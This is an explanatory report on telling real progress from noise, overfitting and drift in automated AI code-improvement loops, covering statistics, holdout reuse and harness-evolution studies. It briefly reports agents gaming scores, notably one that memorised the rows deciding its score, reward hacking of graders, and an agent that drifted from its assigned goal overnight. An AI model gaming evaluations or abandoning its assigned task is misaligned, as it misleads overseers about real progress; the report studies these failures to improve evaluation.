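# Measuring whether automated code-improvement loops make real progress or churn

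## What an improvement loop does and what would count as progress

An improvement loop is an automated cycle in which an AI agent proposes a change to some software, a script runs and scores the changed version, and a rule determines whether to keep the change. The cycle then repeats from the version that was kept. Programmers have long used tools that search for faster settings. Using a language model to propose changes is newer, and the model can attempt almost any code edit, hundreds of times overnight. Developers now run such loops on ordinary codebases, on the agents' own tooling and on the recipes for training AI models. In the last case, the quality of the gains affects how fast AI itself improves.

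An improvement loop's best recorded score can never get worse, because the loop discards any change that doesn't improve it. A chart of steady improvement is therefore weak evidence that the software improved, and judging progress depends mostly on other evidence.

### One turn of the loop

A small public example is *autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026). Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, gave a coding agent a working setup for training a small language model on one graphics processor (GPU) and let it experiment overnight. The setup has three main files. `prepare.py` holds the data preparation and scoring code, which the agent may not change. The agent may change anything in `train.py`, which holds the model and its training procedure. `program.md` holds plain-English instructions that a human writes and revises.

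In each turn of the loop, the agent edits `train.py`, perhaps adjusting a learning rate or swapping one mathematical function for another. The script trains a model for exactly five minutes, then measures its validation bits per byte, which is the average number of bits the model uses to encode each byte of text it did not train on. Lower is better, so if the number fell, the agent keeps the edited file as the new starting point. Otherwise, it restores the old one. In Karpathy's launch post, which Garry's List reproduces, the agent works on a separate branch in the version-control system git and commits its improvements there, which leaves a record of each one.

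At five minutes a run, the loop completes about twelve experiments an hour, or about a hundred in a night. The fixed budget also makes very different edits comparable, since a larger model gets the same five minutes as a smaller one. Karpathy acknowledges that the winner depends on the hardware, so two people's results are not comparable. A commenter in the Hacker News thread that simonpure opened on the project worried that, on modest machines, the five-minute winner would be too small a model to show some of the effects people care about.

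### What the loop may change

Bhavsar's *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement* reduces the literature to four lines of pseudocode: alter the best version so far, score the result, compare the two, and keep the better one. It sorts the systems partly by what they alter. Autoresearch alters a training recipe, which counts as a codebase for this purpose.

Other loops change the harness, which is the prompts, tools, control code and memory that turn a fixed model into an agent. Bhavsar describes LIFE-HARNESS, a system that left the model unchanged and rewrote the code that formats its actions, manages its context and recovers from errors. Its developers tuned that code against one small model, and the gains carried over to seventeen others. The Darwin Gödel Machine, from Sakana AI and the University of British Columbia, edits its own source code and raised its score from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench,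 a set of real software bugs to fix.

The remaining target is the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. SIA, also in Bhavsar's survey, chooses at each step between rewriting the harness and training the weights. On a Chinese legal-classification task, harness edits alone stalled at 50%, and weight training raised the score to 70%.

A bad edit to the harness affects every proposal the agent makes afterwards, whereas one to a product's code stays in that product until someone finds it. Autoresearch is safer in this respect because the agent doing the editing stays the same throughout. Each run trains new weights, but the loop carries only the recipe forward.

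In the Hacker News thread, a reader asked how this differed from hyperparameter tuning, the old practice of automatically searching over settings such as batch size. Karpathy replied that the agent can rewrite the code arbitrarily and use each result to decide what to try next. He also granted that many of the changes it made by default were tuning.

### Checking the autoresearch figures

Bhavsar gives the usual summary of Karpathy's experiment, in which roughly 700 overnight attempts yielded 20 changes that were kept. Training took 11% less time to reach the quality of GPT-2 (OpenAI's 2019 model), and the gains held on a model twice as deep. Fortune (2026) reports the same counts over two days, which is easier to believe. At the public setup's pace of twelve runs an hour, one GPU completes 576 experiments in 48 hours, so even 700 in two days would require a somewhat faster pace.

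Karpathy's own notes, *Leaderboard*, confirm the second half of the summary. They track a contest to train a model that beats GPT-2 on CORE, a combined score over 22 tests, in the least time on a machine with eight H100 GPUs. On 9 March 2026, Karpathy logged an entry whose improvements all came from a private version of autoresearch working on a 12-layer model. Applied to a 24-layer model, these improvements cut training time by 10.9%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. The notes refer to a post on X for the story and include neither the 700 nor the 20, so those two figures come only from the secondary accounts.

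It was a good result, but not the largest improvement on the leaderboard. The previous entry cut the time from 2.76 hours to 2.02, mostly because Karpathy switched to a better training dataset that another contributor had found.

Even an approximate count of attempts is useful, because public records usually lack one. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, reviewed 77 records in a related contest, the NanoGPT speedrun. Four were credited to an AI agent alongside a human. All four were real improvements of shallow to moderate depth, but nobody disclosed how many failed attempts came first, how much computing the agents used, or how closely people steered them.

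### Four claims of rising strength

"The loop made progress" can mean at least four things, each harder to establish than the one before.

1. The score rose on the tuning set, the tasks whose scores decide which changes the loop keeps. (Some papers call it the "evolve set".)
2. The score rose on held-out tasks, which neither the agent nor the selection rule sees during the loop.
3. The gain remains after counting what the search cost and what it did to the code.
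4. The improved system is better at making the next improvement.

Every change that autoresearch keeps satisfies the first claim automatically, because that claim is its rule for keeping changes. The validation text is unseen only in the sense that the small model never trains on it; the loop uses it to evaluate every experiment. Over several hundred decisions, a recipe can come to suit that particular text, so the validation text is the tuning set when judging the loop.

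Karpathy's 24-layer runs are decent evidence for the second claim. The search had used a model half as deep, and the public version's rule for keeping changes doesn't use CORE. Seven repeats of the previous recipe had scored between 0.251 and 0.268 on CORE. Five repeats of the new one averaged 0.269, higher than any of the seven, with less training data per parameter. The margin on validation loss was much smaller (0.71808 against 0.71854), so Karpathy chose not to shorten the training further.

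Improvements found on a small model may not transfer to a larger one. Earlier in the same notes, Karpathy found that a batch size tuned on the 12-layer model was half what a 26-layer model needed. METR raises the same doubt about the speedrun, whose models have 124 million parameters, while the leading companies' models have a hundred billion or more.

Testing the third claim requires comparing the compute the search used with the compute it saves. If the private version kept the five-minute runs, 700 of them used about 58 GPU-hours. The better recipe saves 13 minutes on eight GPUs, or roughly 1.8 GPU-hours each time someone trains the model. The search therefore recovers its compute after about 33 training runs, not counting the cost of the agent. That makes it worthwhile for a recipe that many people reuse, but not for one that its author runs only twice.

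Damage to the code is harder to quantify. Karpathy uses his judgement to weigh a speed gain against the change being "gnarly" or bloating the code, and he wants the change to work across a family of model sizes.

Autoresearch cannot provide evidence on the fourth claim, because the small model it trains never proposes edits. A better training recipe also does not allow more experiments per night, since every run lasts five minutes.

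### Churn, drift and debt

In software metrics, churn is a neutral count of the lines that programmers add, change or delete over a period. For improvement loops, the word is a criticism, meaning changes that use effort and rewrite code without a lasting gain. A commenter in the Hacker News thread noticed a clear example in the early plot of autoresearch results, where the last "kept improvement" was labelled "random seed 42 -> 137". The seed fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the model's starting weights. Changing it adds no new idea to the training method, but the new seed happened to give a better result, so the loop's rule kept the change.

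A little arithmetic shows how far luck can carry a loop. Suppose that none of the agent's edits has any effect, that scores differ only by chance, and that the rule keeps any edit that beats the best score so far. The first edit beats the baseline with probability 1/2. The second is the best of three runs with probability 1/3, and so on down the line. Over 700 edits the expected number kept is

1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/701 ≈ 6.1.

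So a loop that accomplishes nothing will still log about six improvements and produce a descending curve that looks like progress. Accounts of Karpathy's run report 20 surviving changes, well above six, so luck is unlikely to explain all of them. It could still explain some, and we can't tell which from the count alone.

Loops can also do a lot of work that never shows up on the chart. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) covers two weeks and about 10,000 runs in which the AI company had two coding agents compete to improve the optimizer, the part of the training code that updates the weights. The agents reached the target in 2,930 training steps, beating the human record of 2,990. But one of them could spend hours on the same few settings, and when the researchers required every idea to be new, neither agent improved on the baseline.

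Technical debt means shortcuts in code that make later changes slower or riskier. The programmer Ward Cunningham introduced the comparison in 1992, in a report on building a financial product. He argued that shipping first-draft code is like borrowing money. It speeds up development if the team soon repays the debt by rewriting the code, but until then the team pays interest in the form of extra time on every later task. A loop that scores only current performance doesn't measure that extra time. Prime Intellect's agents kept adding components and rarely tried removing any. Some of these additions were making the result worse. When the researchers had one agent simplify its recipe and retune some settings, the record improved by about 20 steps, a third of its final lead over the human record.

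Meir Lehman studied how large programs change over the years and formulated laws of software evolution from the 1970s onward. According to one law, a program in use grows more complex as people modify it, unless someone works specifically to prevent that. According to another, its quality will seem to decline unless its maintainers keep adapting it to changes in its surroundings.

That second law is close to what engineers now call drift, a gradual change in a system's behaviour or score that no one chose and no single edit explains. In machine learning the term usually has a narrower meaning. Harvard's Belfer Center defines model drift as a change in performance caused by shifts in real-world data, behaviour or conditions. Autoresearch is open to drift because it trains each run for a fixed five minutes. If an update to the GPU's software slowed training by a few per cent, every later run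 would get less training done in that time, and good edits would start to score worse than the best run from before the update.

An agent can also drift from its assigned goal. Cerebras, a chip company, left a loop running overnight to reduce memory use. By morning, the agent had instead spent twelve hours of computing time investigating how few weights a model could keep without losing performance. Nothing had crashed, and a log of completed experiments would not have revealed the problem.

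### Automated research and recursive self-improvement

Autoresearch ran without a person in the loop and produced a better way to train a language model. Calling this "AI improving itself" merges two ideas. The *Technical primer*, published in November 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), distinguishes AI R&D automation from recursive self-improvement (RSI). AI R&D automation is the growing delegation of research work to AI systems, including writing and running code, repairing infrastructure, carrying out experiments and, in some projects, proposing ideas. It comes in degrees. RSI is a process in which an improved system becomes better at producing the next improvement. AISI notes that people often reserve the term for the end point, where the whole process runs with no human intervention.

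AI companies have already automated a substantial part of their own research. According to *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, by the AI governance research group GovAI, Anthropic reported that by August 2026 AI systems were completing 26% of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. An OpenAI employee told Scribner (2026), in *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*, that the company had largely automated the training of new experimental models. Humans still directed those experiments, and AISI likewise describes people setting priorities and judging which results to pursue. Under AISI's definition, this is automation short of recursive self-improvement (RSI).

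A loop can run for days without a human and still not be recursive, as autoresearch shows. A company full of human researchers may also get some recursion if each model helps them build the next one faster. For measurement, looking for this feedback is more useful than checking whether humans are involved, since small amounts of it can appear long before the process runs without people.

In Karpathy's design, feedback could enter through `program.md`. He suggests that people revise those instructions over time to find the version that yields the fastest research progress. If an agent revised them instead, the loop would be editing its own harness. One could then test the fourth claim directly by giving the old and revised agents the same starting recipe and budget and seeing which finds more improvements.

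## Telling a gain from noise and drift

Comparing two versions of an agent, or of the code it edits, requires knowing how much the score varies when nothing has changed. An agent that attempts the same 100 tasks twice rarely passes exactly the same ones both times. The noise band is the spread of scores from several runs of one unchanged system, and a gain that fits inside it may be luck. Improvement loops are especially prone to mistaking luck for progress, because their selection rule favours versions with lucky scores.

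### How large a false gain can be

Suppose an agent passes each of n tasks with probability p, independently of the others. The standard error of its pass rate, which is the typical distance between one run's score and the long-run average, is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

With 100 tasks and p = 0.5, this comes to 5 percentage points.

Suppose a loop tries 20 edits, none of which has any effect, and picks the one with the highest score. Each score is another draw from the same distribution. The average maximum of m draws from a standard normal distribution is 1.03 for m = 4, 1.77 for m = 16 and 1.87 for m = 20. With a standard deviation of 5 points, the best of the 20 useless edits will look, on average, about 1.87 × 5 = 9.3 points better than the version it replaces.

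Real agents always pass some tasks and always fail others. In *AgentLens* (2026), across five identical runs of one agent, 15 of 32 test points passed every time, one failed every time and 16 varied. Tasks that always pass or always fail add nothing to the spread between runs. If only 40 of the 100 tasks are uncertain, each still with probability 0.5, the spread falls to √(40 × 0.25)/100, or 3.2 points, and the false gain falls to about 5.9.

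In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran twelve agent configurations ten times each on SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of 500 SWE-bench tasks. The standard deviation of a single run's score was between 0.7 and 1.8 percentage points, with a median of 1.5, and each configuration's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. One agent averaged 31.4% with a standard deviation of 1.0 points, about half what the simple formula predicts, presumably because it consistently passed or consistently failed many of the tasks.

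Setting the model's temperature to 0, which makes it always choose the most likely next token (a word or word fragment), doesn't remove the noise. Small rounding differences in the hardware's arithmetic can still change a token, and one changed token can alter everything after it. In one pair of runs on the same bug, the model's reasoning was identical for the first 93 tokens, then the wording diverged. One run went on to search a single file and produced a broken patch, while the other searched the whole directory and fixed the bug.

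The noise band also differs a lot between models. In *EvoWeb* (2026), a web programming benchmark, the grades of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 varied about six times as much between runs as those of Fable 5. Three runs per model give only a rough estimate, but a band measured on one model can't be assumed to apply to another.

Running the winning edit again and using only the new score removes the false gain. The luck that made a useless edit win doesn't affect the second run, so the edit's second score averages 50%. Averaging the two scores would keep half the bias.

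An edit may also happen to suit the tasks it was tested on but not others like them, and rerunning the same tasks can't remove that kind of luck. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured this effect in small language models that rewrite their own instructions. Each round produced four rewrites, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current instruction on the tuning set. Hu and Tang then scored the results on 600 held-out questions. The final tuning score exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points when the tuning set had 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256.

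Some loops also started from an instruction that was already good. With 16 tuning questions, their reported gains on two tasks were 12.5 and 14.1 points, while held-out accuracy changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points.

### Why reusing one tuning set is worse than testing once

The example of 20 useless edits assumed that all of them were written before anyone saw a score. In a loop, each new edit depends on earlier results, which statisticians call adaptive data analysis. Each score provides a little information about the particular tasks in the tuning set, and later edits can exploit that information, even unintentionally.

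*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) gives an extreme example. A contest has n hidden yes-or-no answers. A participant submits k sets of random guesses, keeps the sets that score at least 50%, and takes a majority vote among them for each answer. Every kept set agrees with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. The final score exceeds 50% by an amount proportional to √(k/n), although the participant knows nothing about the problem and would score 50% on new questions.

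If the participant had fixed all k submissions in advance, the largest error would grow only as √(log k/n). Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 would then multiply that error by about 1.4, compared with 10 under the adaptive attack.

An honest analyst can make the same mistake. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) simulated an analyst working with 10,000 training examples, 10,000 holdout examples and labels chosen by coin flip. The analyst looked for variables that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined 500 of them into a classifier. It scored over 63% on the holdout set, even though any classifier's true accuracy on such labels is 50%. The holdout set was no longer a fair test because the analyst had already used it to choose the variables.

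An algorithm called Thresholdout makes a holdout set reusable by standing between the analyst and the holdout data. For each query, it compares the score on the training set with the score on the holdout set. If the two are close, the analyst gets only the training score. If they differ by more than a slightly randomised threshold, the analyst gets the holdout score with random noise added, and the query counts towards a limit on such queries. Until that limit is reached, every answer is very likely to be within a chosen tolerance of the true value, however the analyst picks the queries. The total number of queries can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as few of them reveal overfitting.

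However, with the theorem's constants, the proof requires roughly seven million examples per unit of budget for 1,000 queries, a tolerance of 5 points and 95% confidence. Dwork and colleagues prevented overfitting in their simulation with only 10,000 examples, using looser settings than the proof requires. A benchmark of a few hundred agent tasks is far too small for the formal guarantee, but a loop can still reveal as little as possible about the holdout.

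Blum and Hardt's simpler algorithm, the Ladder, releases a new score only when a submission beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old best score. Since only a limited number of improvements can clear the margin, participants learn little about the hidden answers. After k submissions of any kind, scored on n hidden examples, the displayed best score is very likely to be within (log(kn)/n)^(1/3) of the true best, up to a constant factor. The guarantee applies only to the leading score. A practical version automatically sets the margin to one standard error of the difference between the new submission and the previous best on the same examples.

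The Ladder works much like an improvement loop that requires a minimum gain, but it also hides the scores of failed attempts. Autoresearch shows the agent every result, so adding a minimum gain to its rule would give only part of the Ladder's protection. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports that participants can still overfit the Ladder severely when the sample is small. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the amount of data the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts. The same would apply to a team of agents that each get their own feedback.

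### Whether agents overfit more than people

In practice, people have overfitted much less than the theory allows. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) summarises the main evidence. Image-recognition models kept almost the same ranking on new pictures as on ImageNet, a benchmark that researchers had reused in thousands of papers. On Kaggle, a machine-learning contest site, rankings on the public leaderboard predicted rankings on private data well.

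Blum and Hardt also found little overfitting when they replayed 1,785 submissions to one Kaggle contest. They suggest that people who only check whether a new entry is well ahead of their previous best are in effect following the Ladder's rule. Agents might behave the same way, but this evidence is mostly about rankings. A loop could rank its versions correctly and still report gains that are much too large.

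One well-known exception among humans resembles an improvement loop. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a Kaggle contest on detecting the Higgs boson, in which Lubos Motl's team led the public leaderboard but finished eighth on the private one. The team had adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to raise the public score, which an agent can do thousands of times.

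Agents also differ in how they treat the score. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), two leading agents ran identical loops to build software that analyses recordings of Quran recitation. One limited itself to general solutions even when they scored lower, while the other memorised the rows that determined its score. Each agent behaved consistently across its runs. The reassuring record of human contestants may therefore not hold for an agent that sees the answers and will use them.

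When the answers are hidden, the evidence is more encouraging. Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, tested a research agent on 30 past Kaggle contests. Earlier agents of this kind had got worse on the final test data as they searched for longer, which researchers had put down to overfitting. AIRA2 uses a procedure called Hidden Consistent Evaluation. Before the search begins, it splits the labelled data once and keeps that split throughout:

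- 80% is for training, and the agent can see all of it.
- 10% is for scoring candidates during the search. The agent sees the scores but not the labels.
- 10% is for choosing the final submission once the search is over. The agent sees neither the labels nor the scores.

A separate container calculates every score, so the agent can't report its own.

The researchers then removed this procedure and let agents make their own validation splits and report their own results. The agents averaged the 56.8th percentile of the contest leaderboards after 24 hours and the 56.3rd after 72, compared with the 71.8th and 76.0th with the procedure. Those averages imply a benefit of 15.0 points at 24 hours and 19.7 at 72, although the paper's text reports 13.0 and 18.4.

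Some of the gap between validation and test performance remained. Picking the final submission by its true test score would have added about 4 points at 24 hours and slightly less at 72. Hambardzumyan and colleagues attribute the decline in earlier systems to noisy evaluation rather than memorisation, though they don't give a numerical split. Their main evidence is that choosing the final submission with the data used during the search worked almost as well as choosing it with untouched data. If the agents had been memorising the search data, the gap between the two results should have grown. Test performance also kept rising throughout.

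This is good evidence against heavy overfitting over three days, but "noise" here includes lucky data splits, misread outputs and bugs in the agents' own scoring code, one of which produced perfect validation scores regardless of the data. The ablation changed all of these at once, along with the agents' opportunity to game their own reports. Hiding the labels also made memorisation difficult from the start. The researchers warn that real overfitting could still appear as agents get more compute.

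### Drift across releases

Noise moves a score around a stable average, while drift moves the average itself. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) kept the model fixed and ran 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, Alibaba's coding harness, on the same 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, twice each. The share of bugs fixed ranged from 23% to 39%, with no significant trend (a rank correlation of 0.208 with release order, p = 0.231). The highest score came from one of the earliest releases.

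Their data also give an estimate of the noise band. The two runs agreed on 87.7% of tasks. Two runs of a task with pass probability p disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), so the 12.3% disagreement implies an average p(1 − p) of about 0.0615. With 50 tasks run twice each, the standard error of a release's score is √(0.0615/100), or about 2.5 points. Even if all 35 releases were equally good, their scores would span around 10 points from best to worst.

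The observed span was 16 points, so some releases probably differed. But Ben Sghaier and colleagues go too far in treating agreement between runs as ruling out randomness. Two neighbouring releases would have to differ by about 7 points for luck to be an unlikely explanation. The study could also have missed a steady improvement of a point or two over the whole series.

The harness's token use shows a much clearer trend. The first nine releases used about 391,000 tokens per task and the latest ones nearly 668,000, an increase of over 70%. The opening prompt had grown by about 8%, and the agent took 18% more turns, resending the whole conversation each time. Some of the rise came in identifiable jumps. One release used 52% more tokens than the previous day's release but fixed the same share of bugs, 26%. In the cases the researchers examined, all the changes responsible had passed the project's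 automated checks.

Human developers steered this project and added features as well as trying to fix more benchmark bugs, so a flat score doesn't mean all their work was churn. A harness can improve steadily when each update responds to observed failures. *Sports Agent* (2026) reports 30 successive versions of a data-analysis harness whose score on a fixed test set rose from 78.2 to 89.0. Several versions were worse than the one before, and the score peaked at version 19. Scoring every version on the same set makes such declines visible, but if developers respond to those scores, the total gain is subject to the reuse problem.

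A score can change for reasons outside the code. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) re-ran the current harness after every round of edits, four times on 48 tasks. Partway through, the researchers doubled the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. The same harness's score then fell from 0.305 to 0.269. With so few tasks, part of this drop could be luck, but comparing the next edit with the old score could have hidden a real gain of up to 3.6 points. The researchers used the new score as the baseline for calculating the final gain.

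Re-running the unchanged version in the same period as the new one guards against drift. Alternating the two works best, because a software update or a busy server then affects both equally.

### A usable acceptance test and its price

A practical test can combine these precautions in four steps.

1. Run the unchanged system about ten times to measure the noise band, and repeat this whenever the model, hardware or settings change.
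2. Run each edit once, and use these scores only to choose a candidate.
3. Run the candidate and the unchanged version alternately on the same tasks, using held-out tasks if there are enough. Ignore the candidate's earlier score.
4. Keep the edit only if the average difference is more than about twice its standard error.

The first step uses ten runs because a standard deviation estimated from three is itself uncertain by about half, compared with a quarter for ten. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) describes running each baseline three times, which is much better than once.

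The third step should compare the versions task by task, because tasks that both versions always pass or both always fail then cancel out. In the example with 40 uncertain tasks out of 100, the standard error of the difference between two single runs is 4.5 points, compared with 7.1 points if the two scores are treated as unrelated pass rates.

The number of runs needed depends on the smallest gain worth detecting. If the real gain is d points and the run-to-run standard deviation is s, each version needs about 16 × (s/d)² runs for an 80% chance of showing a significant difference at the 5% level. This formula reproduces the figures that Bjarnason and colleagues give for SWE-bench Verified, shown in the first row below. The other rows apply it to the two 100-task examples.

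| Spread of one run | Runs per version for a 5-point gain | For a 2-point gain | For a 1-point gain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.5 points (500 tasks) | 2 | 9 | 36 |
| 3.2 points (100 tasks, 40 uncertain) | 7 | 40 | 157 |
| 5 points (100 tasks, all uncertain) | 16 | 99 | 393 |

Both versions need these runs, so confirming a 2-point gain on SWE-bench Verified takes 18 runs, or 9,000 task attempts. It is often better to spend the same number of attempts on new tasks than on repeating old ones. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) finds that one run per problem gives the steadiest score when only the cost of running the model matters. But in practice, writing and verifying new problems usually costs more than running the model.

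For 20 edits in the middle row of the table, the test takes 44 runs: 10 for the noise band, 20 to screen the edits and 14 to confirm a 5-point gain. Just keeping the edit with the best score takes 20. The extra runs mostly protect against false gains, and the test can still miss real ones. If one edit truly adds 5 points and the other 19 do nothing, the good edit gets the top screening score only about 41% of the time. Confirming the top three would help, but it would require another 14 runs and a slightly stricter threshold.

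Hu and Tang's results give reason to doubt that such a test makes the loop itself more productive. When they chose an edit on half of the tuning set and confirmed it on the other half, their loops ended 1.6 points below loops that kept any edit with a better score, a difference that could be due to chance. A strict significance test did worse, losing 7.4 and 12.3 points of held-out gain for two models on one task. But their loops were rewriting short instructions, where a useless edit does little harm. In a codebase, each useless edit leaves code that someone has to maintain, so there is more reason to be strict.

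A team that can't confirm every edit can still check the total gain. Hu and Tang scored the first and latest instructions on 64 questions that the loop had never used for selection. This took 128 evaluations, a tenth of the number that the loop with 16 tuning questions had used to score candidates. The check removed the average bias from the reported gain and cut the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. They estimate that distinguishing a gain of only a few points from noise would take a few hundred unused questions.

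## Testing on tasks and checks the loop never saw

Testing on unused questions of the same kind as the tuning questions is enough to expose a lucky score. It may not expose a harness overfitted to one benchmark's format and grading, and it can miss reward hacking, which means raising the measured score by exploiting the grader instead of doing the task. Running the agent on other benchmarks helps to find an overfitted harness. Finding reward hacking usually takes extra checks on work the agent has already submitted.

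### When gains stay on one benchmark

Most loops that edit a harness add a diagnosis step to the usual cycle. After the current harness has attempted every task in the tuning set, a language model summarises what went wrong, and a model uses that summary to propose several changed harnesses. The loop then scores them all on the same tasks and keeps the best.

*RRSI* (Xia, Han and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by Google researchers, compares four earlier loops of this kind with its own, regularized recursive self-improvement. All five loops started from the same harness, used Claude Opus 4.8 and could try the same number of candidates. They tuned the harness on 120 tasks from Harvey LAB, a benchmark in which the agent reads a folder of legal documents and writes new ones, and a language model grades the result against a long list of criteria. The researchers then tested the finished harnesses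 on 40 Harvey LAB tasks they had set aside and on three benchmarks of other professional work: JobBench, GDPval and APEX-Agents.

| Harness | Harvey LAB, tuning tasks | Harvey LAB, reserved tasks | Average of the three other benchmarks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Starting harness | 89.4 | 86.9 | 39.7 |
| Meta-Harness | 93.0 | 89.2 | 40.6 |
| HarnessX | 91.8 | 89.1 | 39.7 |
| TTHE | 91.1 | 88.5 | 38.0 |
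| AHE | 90.7 | 88.7 | 39.2 |
| RRSI | 90.5 | 89.2 | 43.6 |

All five loops gained between 1.6 and 2.3 points on the reserved Harvey LAB tasks, and testing only on those tasks would have missed the larger differences on the other benchmarks. There, Meta-Harness gained less than a point, HarnessX gained nothing, and AHE and TTHE finished below the harness they started from. RRSI gained about four points, despite having the smallest gain on the tuning tasks.

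The text of the finished harnesses helps explain this. Meta-Harness had added a 730-word instruction that told the agent a strict item-by-item rubric would decide its grade and listed what legal graders look for, such as citations and recommended fixes. TTHE had added about 8,500 words of procedures, roughly 1,000 of which applied only to marked-up versions of a source document. The model had to read all of them even on benchmarks that never ask for such a document. Neither harness named any task, so a search for memorised answers would have found nothing.

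The Meta-Harness instruction might be a real improvement for a law firm whose work resembles Harvey LAB, but it isn't evidence of a better agent in general.

### How RRSI limits the search

RRSI lets the loop edit any part of the harness, but it restricts how the loop uses its scores. One restriction is a budget for the number of separate edits in a candidate. In round t of T, the budget is

b_min + (b_max − b_min) × ½(1 + cos(πt/T)),

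rounded to a whole number. In the coding runs it shrinks from four edits to one over 20 rounds. A large bundle of edits can fit more quirks of the tuning tasks, and if the score rises, nobody can tell which edit was responsible. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, describe related evidence from another system, where editing every part of a harness at once produced worse results on held-out terminal tasks than leaving it alone.

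The model that proposes edits also receives a record of every earlier edit and its result. If three rounds pass without a gain larger than the noise band, the loop reserves one of the next two candidates for a part of the harness that it has not yet changed.

Before a candidate is scored, another model reads the changed code and rejects anything specific to the benchmark, such as task names or answers. Screening first keeps edits that leak benchmark details from getting inflated scores that later rounds would build on. In the coding run, the screen checked 38 candidates and rejected only one outright, because the proposer had mislabelled which component it changed, so there is little direct evidence that the screen caught any overfitting.

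Xia and colleagues first scored the unchanged harness repeatedly to measure how much its score varied by chance. For the coding tasks, this was 3 solved attempts out of 178. The loop rejects any candidate that scores more than this amount below the best score so far. If it compared each candidate only with the previous one, a series of small declines could each be mistaken for noise and add up to a large one.

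Candidates must also earn any extra cost. If the gain ΔS is larger than the noise band, the relative increase in tokens ΔC must satisfy

ΔC ≤ β₀ + β₁ΔS.

For coding, a candidate may use 10% more tokens, plus another 25% for each additional attempt it solves. An early candidate solved seven more attempts, so it could use up to 185% more tokens. It used 130% more, and the loop kept it. A similar candidate solved three more and used 26% more tokens, but the loop rejected it because its gain was inside the noise band. A gain that small doesn't count, so the candidate must instead save tokens or add a kind of component that no earlier accepted edit had touched.

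Finally, if edits to a component have produced no measured gain in the last four or five rounds, the loop instructs the proposer to remove the unproductive parts.

Under all these rules, the Harvey LAB run evaluated 32 candidates over 20 rounds and accepted four edits. The edits make the agent check its work before finishing, partly by reading the file back and listing what is missing. They probably transferred because such checks are useful for almost any task that produces a document.

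### How strong the RRSI evidence is

Xia and colleagues ran the same procedure in three domains. Scores on the tuning sets rose by 6.0 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks), 4.9 on EngDesign (engineering design) and 1.1 on Harvey LAB. The coding harness also gained 1.8 points on SWE-bench Verified, and the engineering harness gained 4.3 on Frontier-Eng, another set of engineering problems. Gains on the three workspace benchmarks ranged from 3.5 to 4.7 points.

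The researchers repeated every search from the beginning, and the average on the workspace benchmarks was 43.7, almost the same as the first run's 43.6. This agreement is reassuring because two searches can easily accept different edits. The SWE-bench result is less certain. The gain was 1.8 points in one search and 1.4 in the other, but the published comparison uses a single score for the starting harness, so an unluckily low baseline would have inflated both. The spread that Bjarnason and colleagues found on this benchmark implies that the difference between two single runs of one agent has a standard deviation of about 2 points. Xia and colleagues' 95% interval for the gain is 1.1 to 4.0 points.

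On Frontier-Eng the interval is even wider, from 1.1 to 12.1. But simulators grade this benchmark, unlike the others, so a harness can't raise its score by writing in a style that a language model prefers.

When the team removed the limits on proposals, the average on the workspace benchmarks fell from 43.6 to 41.9. When they instead removed the stricter rules for keeping candidates, it fell to 41.0. Removing both gave the highest tuning score of these variants, 92.8, but an average of 40.3 on the other benchmarks. The restrictions seem to help generalisation, but the team removed them in groups, so the experiment can't show which ones matter most.

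RRSI's harness used 2.42 million tokens per attempt, compared with 3.80 million for the unrestricted loop and 1.56 million for the starting harness. Part of its gain may therefore come from letting the agent work for longer.

### A held-out set that decides what to keep

*Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler rule to prevent regressions. It divides a benchmark's tasks into two parts and shows the proposer only the failures from one. The loop accepts an edit if the pass rate rises on at least one part and falls on neither. It then merges all the accepted edits into the next harness.

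The method raised pass rates both on the tasks whose failures the proposer saw and on the other tasks, for all nine combinations of three models and three benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, for example, MiniMax M2.5 went from 43.0% to 50.0% on the first group of tasks and from 40.5% to 61.9% on the second.

The loop uses scores on these other tasks to decide whether to accept each edit, so the tasks serve as a second tuning set, although Zhang and colleagues call them held-out. The acceptance rule also makes no allowance for random variation in scores. An edit that does nothing has at least an even chance of matching or beating the old score on each of the two sets, so roughly one in four useless edits will be accepted. The published percentages are consistent with 42 scored attempts on the held-out set, in which case a single lucky success would raise the score by 2.4 percentage points.

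The rule is a sensible regression test because it blocks edits that clearly break something. Hiding the failures also makes it harder for the proposer to tailor an edit to particular tasks. Measuring how much the final harness has improved would still require a third set of tasks that the loop had never used.

### A research agent that rewrites itself

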